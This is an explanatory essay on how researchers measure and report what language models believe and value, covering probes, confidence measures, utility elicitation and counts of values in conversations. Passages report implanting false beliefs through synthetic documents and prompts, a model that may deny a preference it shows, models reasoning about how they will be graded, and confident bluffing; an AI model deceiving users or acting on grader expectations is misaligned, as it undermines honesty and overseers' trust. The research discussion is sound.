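Most of the research concerns *language models*, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every *token* (a word or part of a word) that might come next. After "The capital of France is", it should give "Paris" a high probability and "banana" a very low one. To write a reply, the software picks a token, usually at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model calculates the probabilities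 in many layers, and researchers call the numbers these layers produce the model's *activations*.

Developers usually make a chatbot in two stages. In *pre-training*, they adjust the model until it predicts huge amounts of existing text well. In *fine-tuning*, they adjust it further, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly.

### Four numbers for one claim

Suppose a researcher wants to know how confident a model is that Elizabeth I died in 1603, the date that Kate wrote in her exam. She tries four methods (the results are invented):

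| Method | What the researcher does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word probability | She asks "Did Elizabeth I die in 1603?" and compares the probabilities of answers that agree and answers that disagree. | 0.91 |
| Agreement across answers | She asks "In what year did Elizabeth I die?" 100 times and counts how often the model writes "1603". | 0.82 |
| Stated confidence | She asks how confident the model is, and it writes "95%". | 0.95 |
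| Probe | She gives the model a sentence that states the date, and runs a separate program on its activations. | 0.70 |

A *probe* is a small program that learns to tell true sentences from false ones using only a model's activations. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one by Bürger and colleagues that correctly classified about 94% of a test set of clear truths and falsehoods, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, a small model. That figure is the probe's accuracy over many sentences, not the model's confidence in any of them. But it suggests that when a model writes something false, its activations may still contain the information that it is false.

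If belief requires a credence of 0.9, the model believes that Elizabeth died in 1603 by the first and third methods but not by the second and fourth. Averaging the results gives about 0.85, but that makes sense only if all four roughly measure one quantity, and they may not. The yes-or-no question supplies the date, whereas the open question lets the model answer 1601 or 1602. The model may write "95%" because people who discuss Tudor history tend to sound confident. The probe's 0.70 depends partly on which sentences the researcher used to train it.

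Some of the results also depend on settings that the researcher chooses. One of these is *temperature*. Before a model gives out probabilities, it gives each token a score *x*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with this formula, where *T* is the temperature:

probability of a token = e^(*x*/*T*) / (the sum of e^(*x*/*T*) over all tokens)

A low temperature increases the lead of the most likely token, and a high one evens out the probabilities. If "yes" and "no" were the only possible answers, a model that gave "yes" 0.91 at a temperature of 1 would give it about 0.99 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 0.76 at a temperature of 2. Nobody would say that the model had become more or less sure about Elizabeth. Another setting restricts the choice to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a set limit. Suppose for simplicity that "1603"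 is a single token with a probability of 0.82. With a limit of 0.8, it would be the only token left, so the model would write "1603" every time.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, suggest that researchers can avoid these distortions by sampling from all tokens at the temperature the developers used in training, typically 1. Even then, they say, we have no account of why the frequency of a model's answer should reflect its credence. They trust a single stated confidence like "95%" even less, because the model might have written "90%" in another sample.

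### Whether such reports are literal and true

Researchers often write that a model is "75% confident" of something. Keeling and Street ask whether researchers mean this literally, whether models have credences at all, and whether the usual methods would detect them.

They answer yes to the first question. Researchers report models' confidence about films, logic and many other subjects, so "the model is 91% confident" isn't just shorthand for a claim about which word comes next. If 80% of the answers that a model marks "80%" are correct, the number is useful whatever lies behind it. But many of these researchers also say they want models to be *honest* about their own confidence, and they worry that a model could get the numbers right by imitating a well-informed person. That worry makes sense only if they think the model has some confidence of its own to be honest about.

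Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences, but they find the evidence inconclusive. Either credences or a good grasp of the statistical patterns in language might explain how a model can find its way around an imaginary building described in text. The success of probes shows that activations contain information about what is true, but the state that carries this information needn't be a belief. A probe could also use desires, if a model somehow had desires that were stronger for true claims than for false ones. Even a belief-like state might not come in degrees.

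If models have no credences, every literal report of a model's credence is false. If they do have credences, the reports may still be generally false because the methods used don't track those credences. A researcher can avoid both risks by reporting what she measured. For example, "The model wrote '1603' in 82 of 100 answers" is true whether or not the model has credences.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

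Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, are more optimistic about getting a credence out of next-word probabilities. They call their proposal the *Minimal Assent Connection*. Ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that simply agree, such as "yes", "yeah" and "indeed". Call the total *A*, and let *D* be the total for replies that simply disagree. Then:

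credence in *p* = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

Here is how the model might have arrived at 0.91 for Elizabeth:

| Reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.74 |
| Other ways to agree | 0.07 |
| "No" and other ways to disagree | 0.08 |
| "Probably" | 0.08 |
| Anything else | 0.03 |

The probability of "yes" alone, 0.74, is too low because it leaves out other ways to agree. Adding those gives 0.81, which is still too low because some of the remaining probability goes to replies that don't address the question, such as a refusal to discuss it. Counting only replies that agree or disagree gives 0.81 / 0.89, or about 0.91.

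Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it, partly because of replies like "probably". If "yes" counts and "triangle" doesn't because only "yes" expresses a view about the claim, then "probably" should count too. But nobody knows how to combine a 0.08 probability of replying "probably" with the probability that the word itself expresses.

Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged replies when calculating a model's credence so that they can ask whether its hedges fit that credence. They couldn't ask this if the hedges had helped to determine the credence. Excluding hedges leads to odd results when a model hedges most of the time. Suppose a model gives "probably" a probability of 0.8, "yes" 0.199 and "no" 0.001. Its credence is then 0.199 / 0.2, or 0.995, so they would have to say that it is nearly certain and that its hedges don't fit. It seems just as natural to say that a model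 that usually answers "probably" isn't nearly certain.

Keeling and Street also object that the probabilities can change when someone rewords the question, for example to "Is it true that Elizabeth I died in 1603?" This objection is weaker, because people's answers also change with the wording, and we don't conclude that people have no credences. A small change would be a reason to report a range, as with Kaplan's investigator. If the probability changed from 0.9 to 0.4, it would be hard to say that it described a view about Elizabeth.

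Hofweber and colleagues also acknowledge that their formula measures "revealed belief", or what a model's answers suggest it believes, so it would give the wrong result for a model that had learned to lie.

They also doubt that every language model has beliefs for the formula to measure. A belief is defective if it is false, but falsely imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant is not a defect. They argue that the internal states of a model that has only been pre-trained are like neither beliefs nor imaginings, because those states succeed if they help to predict text, including text full of mistakes. Fine-tuning can change this by rewarding truthful answers, and some of the states may then count as beliefs, though they admit that this training actually rewards whatever the human raters *think* is true.

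### Four conditions on a state inside the model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reject a similar argument, that a model can't know anything because it only predicts text. Evolution favoured creatures that left more offspring, and people came to keep track of what is true because this helped them reproduce. Predicting text well might require a model to do the same.

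They don't think we can find a model's beliefs by the methods that Ramsey and de Finetti used on people. We can't pay a model when it wins a bet, and it might not care about money if we could. But we can see and change everything inside it, so they look for beliefs there. A state inside a model is belief-like, they say, to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- *Accuracy:* it mostly marks true claims as true, at least on subjects where we would expect the model to be right.
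- *Coherence:* it treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" like "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a claim and its negation as opposites.
- *Uniformity:* it works in the same way for geography, history and every other subject.
- *Use:* the model relies on it in working out what to write.

A state can meet each of these conditions in part. Accuracy is the easiest to test, but it is not enough on its own. Researchers can test it only with settled facts, and true statements about settled facts also tend to be easy to check online and believed by most Westerners. A probe that seems to detect truth may be detecting one of those other properties instead.

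*Still no lie detector for language models* (2025) examines a probe by Azaria and Mitchell. Their sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but not "Paris is not the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probe's accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is no better than guessing. Its accuracy still fell when they first trained the probe on other negated sentences.

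We can test whether a model's answers are coherent without knowing which are right. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a model shouldn't be confident of both. However, the claims people widely believe are nearly as coherent as the true ones, so coherence isn't enough to identify what a model believes either.

The conditions help to interpret the probe's 0.70 for "Elizabeth I died in 1603". The same probe should give 0.30 to "Elizabeth I did *not* die in 1603". If it gives 0.60 instead, it is a poor guide to the model's view. If changing the activations the probe reads doesn't affect what the model writes about Elizabeth, the probe may have found information that the model never uses.

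In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Mendozza and Søgaard tested all four conditions. They trained probes on activations from the main stream that runs through a model's layers and from single *attention heads*, the components that move information from one token to another. Large models did well on accuracy. To test use, they pushed the activations in the direction that a probe had identified as "true", and this reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was only moderate. The models met the uniformity condition when the probes were trained on varied data. The results were especially encouraging for single heads.

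Their test of use answers the most serious doubt about earlier probes, that they might be detecting something irrelevant. The moderate coherence matters more for reporting a particular belief. A model could have belief-like states in general and still have no definite view about when Elizabeth died, if "she died in 1603" and "she was dead by 1604" get very different scores. Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold for sufficient coherence, so moderate coherence may or may not be enough.

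Some philosophers distrust this approach, which *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes as listing the typical features of a belief and then crediting a model with a belief if some state inside it has those features. As the title suggests, the objection is that we also need to look at what the model does.

### Judging a model by what it does

Schwitzgebel's dispositional account doesn't require probes, since even his aliens could have beliefs whatever was going on inside them. In *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, he applies the account to AI systems and gives another reason to ignore inner workings. Suppose Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous. Jordan would act, feel and reason just as she does, but he works differently inside, so someone insists he only "schmelieves" it. You would still want a word for what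 they share, and Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" is already that word.

A computer could therefore have beliefs even though it works quite differently from a brain. But the stereotype for a belief includes conscious experiences, such as surprise, so a system without any could at best be an in-between believer, however well it behaved. Schwitzgebel expects people to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious.

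In the meantime, Schwitzgebel suggests a new term, *belief\**, which means belief without any commitment to consciousness. A hospital robot has the belief\* that the pills are in the second drawer if it behaves in the right ways. The model has the belief\* that Elizabeth died in 1603 if it gives that date, corrects a user who writes "1605", and works out that a letter from 1604 can't be hers. Schwitzgebel predicts that people will find the term convenient and will often forget the asterisk.

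Belief\* is useful because most people who ask what a model believes want to know what it will write. It still needs a threshold, since a model may correct "1605" in one conversation and accept it in the next. Herrmann and Levinstein think behaviour is a poor basis for finding stable beliefs in models, so they look inside them. But a probe can't show whether the model will correct the user, so a reporter who cares about that has to test the model in conversation.

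In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (*Philosophy of AI*), Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that having beliefs and desires requires both internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They think models clearly have such representations. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or indicating that there was a board. Probes of its activations nevertheless classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%.

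They go on to answer three objections:

- *Models have never seen anything.* Their only contact with a rainbow is the word "rainbow", so how could they represent one?
- *Models are "stochastic parrots".* Their training rewards them for predicting words, not for representing the world.
- *Models memorise.* They get by on stored text and shallow shortcuts.

Othello-GPT is a good reply to the third, because the game has far too many possible positions for a model to store them all. It also counts against the second, since the model seems to have worked out the board *in order to* predict moves. It helps less with the first, because a list of Othello moves completely determines the board position, while no list of sentences about rainbows can determine what one looks like.

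Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have stable dispositions to act. Models' behavior in games suggests that they can plan, but it isn't clear that their output is steady enough for goals to be the best explanation of it. If belief requires such dispositions, it is also open whether models have beliefs, however well they represent Othello boards. Goldstein and Levinstein mention but do not pursue the possibility that our ordinary concepts give no definite answer about things so unlike us.

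### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Researchers can deliberately give a model a false belief and then examine the result, which they could never do to Nadia. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims, one at a time, in the model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022. Others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two objects cuts the pull to an eighth rather than a quarter.

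They compared three methods. The first put a persuasive description of the false fact in the prompt, and the second edited the parts of the model that seemed to store the true one. The third, *synthetic document finetuning*, trained the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbook pages and other documents written as if the false fact were true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

They measured what they call *belief depth* in three ways:

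- *Generality.* Does the model use the fact when nobody mentions it? They asked a model with the false belief that cakes bake at 450°F to write code for a smart oven, and to estimate what a bakery spends on maintenance, since hotter ovens wear out sooner.
- *Robustness.* Does the fact survive a challenge? They told the model that someone had just trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.
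- *Internal representation.* Do probes find that the fact looks like the model's genuine knowledge?

Prompting did well on the first measure, since the prompted models used most of the false facts in their work. But they often gave the facts up when challenged, and their activations for these facts still differed from those for genuine knowledge. Editing did poorly on all three measures. Training on documents usually did well on all three, and some models trained this way even tried to persuade the other model. But when the claim was absurd, the belief was fragile and the activations differed from those for genuine knowledge.

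The measures can therefore disagree about whether the prompted model believes cakes bake at 450°F. We would say that it does if we looked only at generality, but not if we looked only at robustness. Slocum and colleagues conclude that it doesn't genuinely believe this, which seems right, since it behaves like someone playing along. But robustness resembles the firmness of a belief, and Nadia began to doubt the 23:10 train as soon as another guest questioned it. Giving up a claim under pressure doesn't show that one never believed it. The activations are better evidence that the prompted model was playing along.

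The model with the false belief about gravity is more like Ruth, who said one thing about the train and did another. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the mistake in a text that stated the law, it identified the law as the mistake. A divided report would show that the model calculates with the law but rejects it when asked to look for a mistake, a difference that a single score for depth would hide.

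Training a separate model for every false fact is slow, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe whatever appeared in a specially marked part of its prompt. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document, and tested it on new facts. Their *belief rate* is the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

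A belief rate of 0.86 is a share of responses, not a credence, so it could come from a model that fully accepts most facts and rejects the rest. The measure is also stricter than the one we use for people. The original model scored low mainly because, when it went along with a fact, it nearly always said where the fact came from. If Nadia said "According to the timetable, it's 23:10", nobody would conclude that she didn't believe it. Sutradhar and Roger have a reason to be strict, since a model that cites its prompt may be treating the fact as an instruction.

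Their results also depended on the test. When a user asked whether the model was sure, and then said that authoritative sources disagreed, the model gave in more often than models trained on a single fact. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the facts without citing the prompt. Its belief rate rose, but they warn that this training made the rate harder to trust, because a model can learn not to mention the prompt without coming to believe anything. So they also checked how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" showed up in its activations as it answered. In the original model, these words showed up strongly when it dealt with a false fact, but in the trained models they showed up hardly more than for a true fact. This check is better evidence than the belief rate, since they hadn't trained the model to pass it.

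### Whose belief it is

Suppose a user asks the model to play a courtier in 1590, and it writes that Her Majesty is in excellent health. It would be a mistake to report that the model believes Elizabeth I is alive. The courtier believes it, in the way characters in novels believe things. In another conversation, a user insists that Elizabeth died in 1602. The model then uses 1602 for the rest of that conversation, but in the next one it writes "1603" again.

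A report of what an AI system believes could be about *the model*, meaning what stays the same from one conversation to the next, about *a character* that someone has asked the model to play, or about *one conversation*, including whatever the user has said in it. Goldstein and Levinstein draw a related distinction between a language model and the chatbot that a company builds on it. They think questions about representation are mainly about the language model, and questions about dispositions to act are mainly about the chatbot.

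Capable models can keep a character's beliefs apart from the facts. When Steele, Wen and Han (2026) told such models that Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really red, the models answered "blue" about Anna and "red" about the cup. The paper's title, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, suggests that the model uses one internal slot for the colour in both cases, and that a separate mechanism selects which colour goes into the answer. If so, a probe that finds "blue" in the activations may have found only what Anna believes.

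According to the web page for the study, fine-tuned models with 3 billion parameters scored 0.36 on this kind of question, close to chance, while those with 7 or 8 billion scored 0.91. Models without fine-tuning did no better than chance at first, but some scored 1.00 when the prompt led them through the reasoning, so these models evidently had the information but had failed to use it. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto et al., 2025) also found that larger and fine-tuned models represent other people's beliefs better, but that changes to the prompt easily disrupt these representations.

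Implanted facts also differ in whether the model holds them by itself or only with a particular prompt. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents about baking cakes at 450°F, the training changed the model itself, so the effect lasted through every later conversation. When they put the same claim in a prompt, the effect lasted only as long as the prompt was there. Sutradhar and Roger's model is permanently disposed to accept what is in the marked part of its prompt, but it accepts each fact only while the prompt is there. "The model believes that cakes bake at 450°F" is a fair report only in the first case. In the other two, the reporter should add "when the prompt says so".

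The researcher could write, "In 82 of 100 new conversations, all at a temperature of 1 and with no character to play, the model gave 1603 as the year of Elizabeth's death." A reader can use that sentence to decide whether to rely on the model for dates, but will need a different test to find out whether the model will still answer 1603 when a user insists on 1602.

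## Reporting what an AI system values

Researchers can check a probe for belief against claims they know to be true regardless of what a model writes, such as that Elizabeth I died in 1603. They have no similar check for values, because nobody has a list of what a model really cares about. Developers still publish claims about what their models value. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model scores "particularly high on adherence to Claude's constitution", a document that describes the values Anthropic wants its models to have. It adds that the model "more frequently prioritizes" having channels for input, such as being consulted about its successor.

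Suppose a journalist shortens the first claim to "the model values honesty". Honesty covers several kinds of behaviour, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Opus 4.8, was much less likely than any of its predecessors to fail to report flawed code. For Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave answers it was unsure of. A model that admitted to bad code but bluffed about facts would be like Owen, who is honest with everyone except his friends, and the journalist's sentence would leave out the exception.

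These tests also don't show how much weight honesty gets against other things. To find that out, researchers make models choose.

### Building a scale from choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 that included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments they ran each prompt ten times. They also swapped the order of the two outcomes, so that a habit of answering "A" wouldn't look like a preference.

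They then looked for numbers, or *utilities*, that would account for the choices. Their method assumes that the utility of each outcome varies a little from one choice to the next, and that the model picks whichever outcome is higher at the time. If *μ* is an outcome's average utility and *σ* measures how much it varies, then:

probability of choosing *x* over *y* = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

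The function Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. The probability is 0.5 when the averages are equal and approaches 1 as they move apart.

Here is a small example, with invented results. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the bottom of the fraction be 1 for every pair.

| First outcome | Second outcome | How often the model picks the first | Gap in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
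| A user hears about a flaw in her business plan | She goes away happy without hearing about it | 84% | 1.0 |
| She goes away happy without hearing about it | She gets a reply a minute sooner | 69% | 0.5 |

If we assign the faster reply a utility of 0, the outcome where the user is happy has a utility of 0.5, and the one where she hears about the flaw has a utility of 1.5. We can test these utilities on a comparison we haven't used yet, since they imply that the model should prefer telling her about the flaw to replying sooner in Φ(1.5), or about 93%, of cases. If it does so in only 60%, these utilities don't describe its preferences.

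Even when the utilities fit the model's choices, a utility of 1.5 for telling the truth doesn't mean that the model values it. We could add 10 to all three utilities without changing any prediction, just as we could rescale Nadia's preferences about the lift. The top outcome in a list may also be only the least bad. And the gap between two utilities reflects both how strongly the model prefers one outcome and how consistently it chooses. A model might choose honesty 99% of the time because honesty matters far more to it, or because honesty matters slightly more and its choices involve little randomness.

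Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities predicted choices more accurately in larger models. They also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models did so in fewer than 1% of them.

That shows that the models' choices follow some order, but the order may not reflect what they value. A model that always picked the outcome with the more cheerful wording would hardly ever produce a cycle either. In a more telling test, they asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum, and compared the answers with utilities calculated from its choices between pairs. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, so the order carried over to a different kind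 of question.

### Ten lives for one

Mazeika and colleagues also worked out how much of one thing a model would give up for another. They used outcomes that involved different numbers of lives, and fitted a curve for each country:

utility of saving *N* lives = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

Suppose *a* is 1 for two countries, and *b* is 2.3 for the first and 0 for the second. Saving one life in the first country then has a utility of 2.3. Saving ten lives in the second has about the same utility, because ln(10) is about 2.3, so the exchange rate is ten to one. Using this method, they found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. They note that the model may deny favouring one country's people if someone asks it directly.

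Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the ranking of countries came from forcing the model to choose. They had GPT-4o compare lives in the same 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison.

The model's neutral answer and its forced choices are both answers to a questionnaire, and nobody's life depended on either. Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as a way to collect *stated* preferences. Juliet's grading tells us something that her arguments for equality don't, but this is a reason not to assume that the forced choices likewise show what the model really values while the neutral answer shows only what it professes.

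Yet the neutral answers don't fully explain the exchange rate. If someone who thought all lives equal had to choose between one American and one Japanese person, they might break the tie by habit, but they would still save ten people rather than one. Khan and colleagues averaged the model's ratings and did not recalculate the exchange rates, which come from fitted curves rather than any single choice. A direct test would offer the model ten American lives or one Japanese life, in both orders, with "no preference" as a third answer. Without such a test, the two studies together support only the narrow report that GPT-4o ranked lives unequally by country when it had to choose.

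Mazeika and colleagues have a way to detect indifference in forced choices. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. When they raised the sum to $10,000 it always took the money, and when they lowered it to $1,000 it always took the car. They conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference, and they found that counting such cases as 50–50 made the utilities fit better. This is convincing for the car, but a model with no attitude to either outcome could also end up at 50–50, and we couldn't tell it from a model that thought them equally good by that number alone.

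### Changing the question

Khan and colleagues tested whether models' answers about values stay the same when questions are asked differently in ways that shouldn't matter. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Sometimes they reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the number of an answer instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in 15 countries.

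In another experiment, the models judged pairs of cover letters that had the same content but differed in tone, such as individualist versus collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six contrasts in tone. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also significantly changed the results for three of the six.

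Mazeika and colleagues' own checks were more reassuring. GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same across seven languages and when the prompts had typing errors, different option labels, or a long stretch of software code before the question.

The two sets of results are compatible. Mazeika and colleagues kept the forced choice in all these checks, so they didn't vary the feature that changed the results for the 11 countries. They also measured the correlation between whole sets of utilities. This correlation can be high even if close comparisons change, because an asteroid strike will probably rank below a gift of $500,000 in any language. Reports about values often concern the close comparisons, such as whether a model puts honesty above a user's feelings. Khan and colleagues warn that their own experiments are also limited, and they don't claim that such tests are worthless.

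### The reason a model gives

We could also ask a model what mattered to it in a particular choice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) compares models' answers to this question with what their choices showed. In one version, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and patient adherence, and then named the attribute that had mattered most. Freedman and Toni tested four models, each with and without extended reasoning.

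From 400 of these problems, they estimated a weight for each attribute. The weights give the odds that the model will choose drug A:

ln(odds of A) = *b* + (weight 1 × difference 1) + … + (weight 4 × difference 4)

Each difference is the number of steps by which A beats B on that attribute, and *b* allows for a general leaning towards A. Suppose that *b* is 0, efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety has a weight of 0.9 (invented figures). Drug A is one step more effective but two steps less safe, and the drugs are otherwise equal. Then:

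ln(odds of A) = (1.2 × 1) + (0.9 × −2) = −0.6

so the model should choose A about 35% of the time. Safety decides this choice even though efficacy has the greater weight, because the drugs differ more in safety. A model that answered "safety" would be right about the choice, but a reporter who concluded that it generally puts safety first would be wrong.

Across drugs and two similar subjects, the weights predicted the models' choices on new problems 80.4% of the time, but the attribute a model named matched the one the weights indicated only 61.0% of the time. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so they weren't naming attributes at random. Some mismatches were near ties. The mismatch rate was 42% in the quarter of cases where the two leading attributes were closest and 11% in the quarter where they were furthest apart.

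Freedman and Toni then removed one attribute at a time from the prompt in 314 cases of mismatch. Removing the attribute the weights picked out changed the model's choice in 59% of cases, compared with 36% for the attribute the model had named. In these cases, the weights were a better guide to the model's choices than its own account, though the attribute it named often mattered too.

But a weight in this experiment needn't reflect a value. The prompts told the models to choose the drug that would help patients most over five years, so a model that gives efficacy a large weight may simply believe that effective drugs do that. To find out whether a model values safety for its own sake, researchers would have to change the goal and see whether safety kept its weight. Freedman and Toni claim only that the models behave as if they have local priorities, and even these were not very steady. When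 Freedman and Toni reordered or repeated a problem, two answers named the same attribute only about 62% of the time.

### Counting values in conversations

A different approach is to see which values come up when people use a model. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) started with 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for judgement and not just facts. Another Claude model then listed the values in each, counting any consideration about what is good or right that seemed to guide a reply. If a user complained about her job and Claude suggested reshaping her role, that could count as "personal agency". Human reviewers checked a sample and found that 98.8% of the values fitted the conversation.

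The list had 3,307 values. The most common were:

| Value | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 23.4% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% |
| Transparency | 17.4% |
| Clarity | 16.6% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% |

How often Claude expresses a value depends mostly on what people ask for, so a higher count doesn't show that it values professionalism more than transparency, or either of them more than preventing harm. If a model helps with 97 harmless requests and refuses three dangerous ones, helpfulness appears in 97 conversations and harm prevention in only three, but the model chose harm prevention every time the two conflicted. In the real data, Claude strongly resisted a user's values in 3.0% of conversations, and "harm prevention" was one of the values it tended to express in them. These conversations are better evidence of its priorities than the thousands in which it handled routine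 requests, such as improving a cover letter.

The counts can't support comparisons between Claude and users either. "Authenticity" appeared on Claude's side in 6.0% of conversations and on the user's side in 3.8%, but Huang and colleagues included values that Claude's replies only implied, while counting users' values only if users stated them.

Appearing in the list is not enough for a "yes" either. Undesirable values such as "dominance" and "amorality" also appeared, mostly in about 0.01% of conversations, or roughly 30 of the 308,210. Huang and colleagues suspected that users had tricked the model in these conversations, and passed them on to Anthropic's safety teams. It would be absurd to summarize 30 such conversations as "Claude values dominance".

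### What a yes or no would need

Smith's importance, certitude and robustness correspond roughly to strength, certainty and stability, which the methods for studying models measure unequally:

| Method | Strength | Certainty | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities from paired choices | Gaps between outcomes, or exchange rates | Not separated from strength | Tested by changing the language, wording or labels |
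| Survey answers and ratings | The point the model picks on the scale | Not measured | Tested by changing the scale, order or role |
| Weights from choices between drugs | The weight of each attribute, given the goal | Not measured | Tested by reordering and repeating the problem |
| Counts from conversations | Not measured | Not measured | Shown only by how evenly a value appears across tasks |

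These results don't show how certain a model is. If it picks honesty over kindness 60% of the time, it may be unsure which matters more, or sure that they matter almost equally. Its own estimate of how sure it is would be as hard to interpret as "95%" was for the date of Elizabeth's death. The stability tests also mostly change how a question is presented, so they don't show whether a model would keep its priorities after hearing a good argument against them, which is closer to what Smith meant.

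To conclude from any of these measurements that "the model values honesty", a reporter needs a cut-off and a list of the temptations that honesty has to outrank. For Owen, these were the ordinary temptations to lie. For a chatbot, they might be pleasing the user, finishing sooner and getting a better grade in a test. Suppose a model tells the truth in 96% of cases where a lie would please the user, 93% where it would save time, and 71% where it would earn a better grade, an average of about 87%. The model values honesty if the rule is an average of at least 85%, but not if it must reach 85% against each temptation. Under the second rule, the reporter should say where the model falls short.

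A model might report flawed code because it expects a grader to reward it for doing so. This is a realistic worry, since Anthropic noticed that Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, although this seemed to have only modest effects on its behaviour. Researchers can investigate by removing any sign of a test and seeing whether the model still reports the flaw.

Most accounts of valuing also mention feelings, and no measurement here shows whether a model has any. A reporter could follow Schwitzgebel's example and say that the model values\* honesty, meaning that it gives honesty the right sort of weight, whether or not it has feelings about honesty.

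### Values or patterns of response

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Their best evidence is that the same utilities help predict choices between pairs, answers to open questions and choices between gambles. In larger models, the utility of a gamble is closer to the average utility of its possible results, as it should be for someone who weighs outcomes by how likely they are. Probes can also predict the utilities from a model's activations. If a person's choices were consistent in these ways, we would readily use them to say what she valued.

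Khan and colleagues think models largely construct their answers in response to how researchers ask. If a person favoured one country's people on one form but had no preference on another because it had an extra box, they would not seem to have deep convictions on the matter. Utilities can also be weakly linked to open answers. In a small Llama model that Mazeika and colleagues studied, only 36.6% of open answers matched the option with the highest utility. Goldstein and Levinstein's doubt about whether models' outputs are steady enough to show goals applies here too.

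Describing the results as patterns of response still leaves open whether the model has values. On Jahn and Beck's surface account, which requires only dispositions, a broad and steady enough pattern would *be* a value. GPT-4o's ranking of countries is too narrow a pattern, since it disappeared when the model could choose a neutral answer. A pattern of honesty that held with and without a grader, in code and in conversation, and even when it lost some of the user's approval would be much harder to dismiss. Someone who accepts the layer account would also want evidence of an inner state behind the behaviour. Probes that predict utilities are a start, but they would still have to pass the test of use that Herrmann and Levinstein set for beliefs. In the case of honesty, changing the activations that the probe reads should make the model more or less honest.
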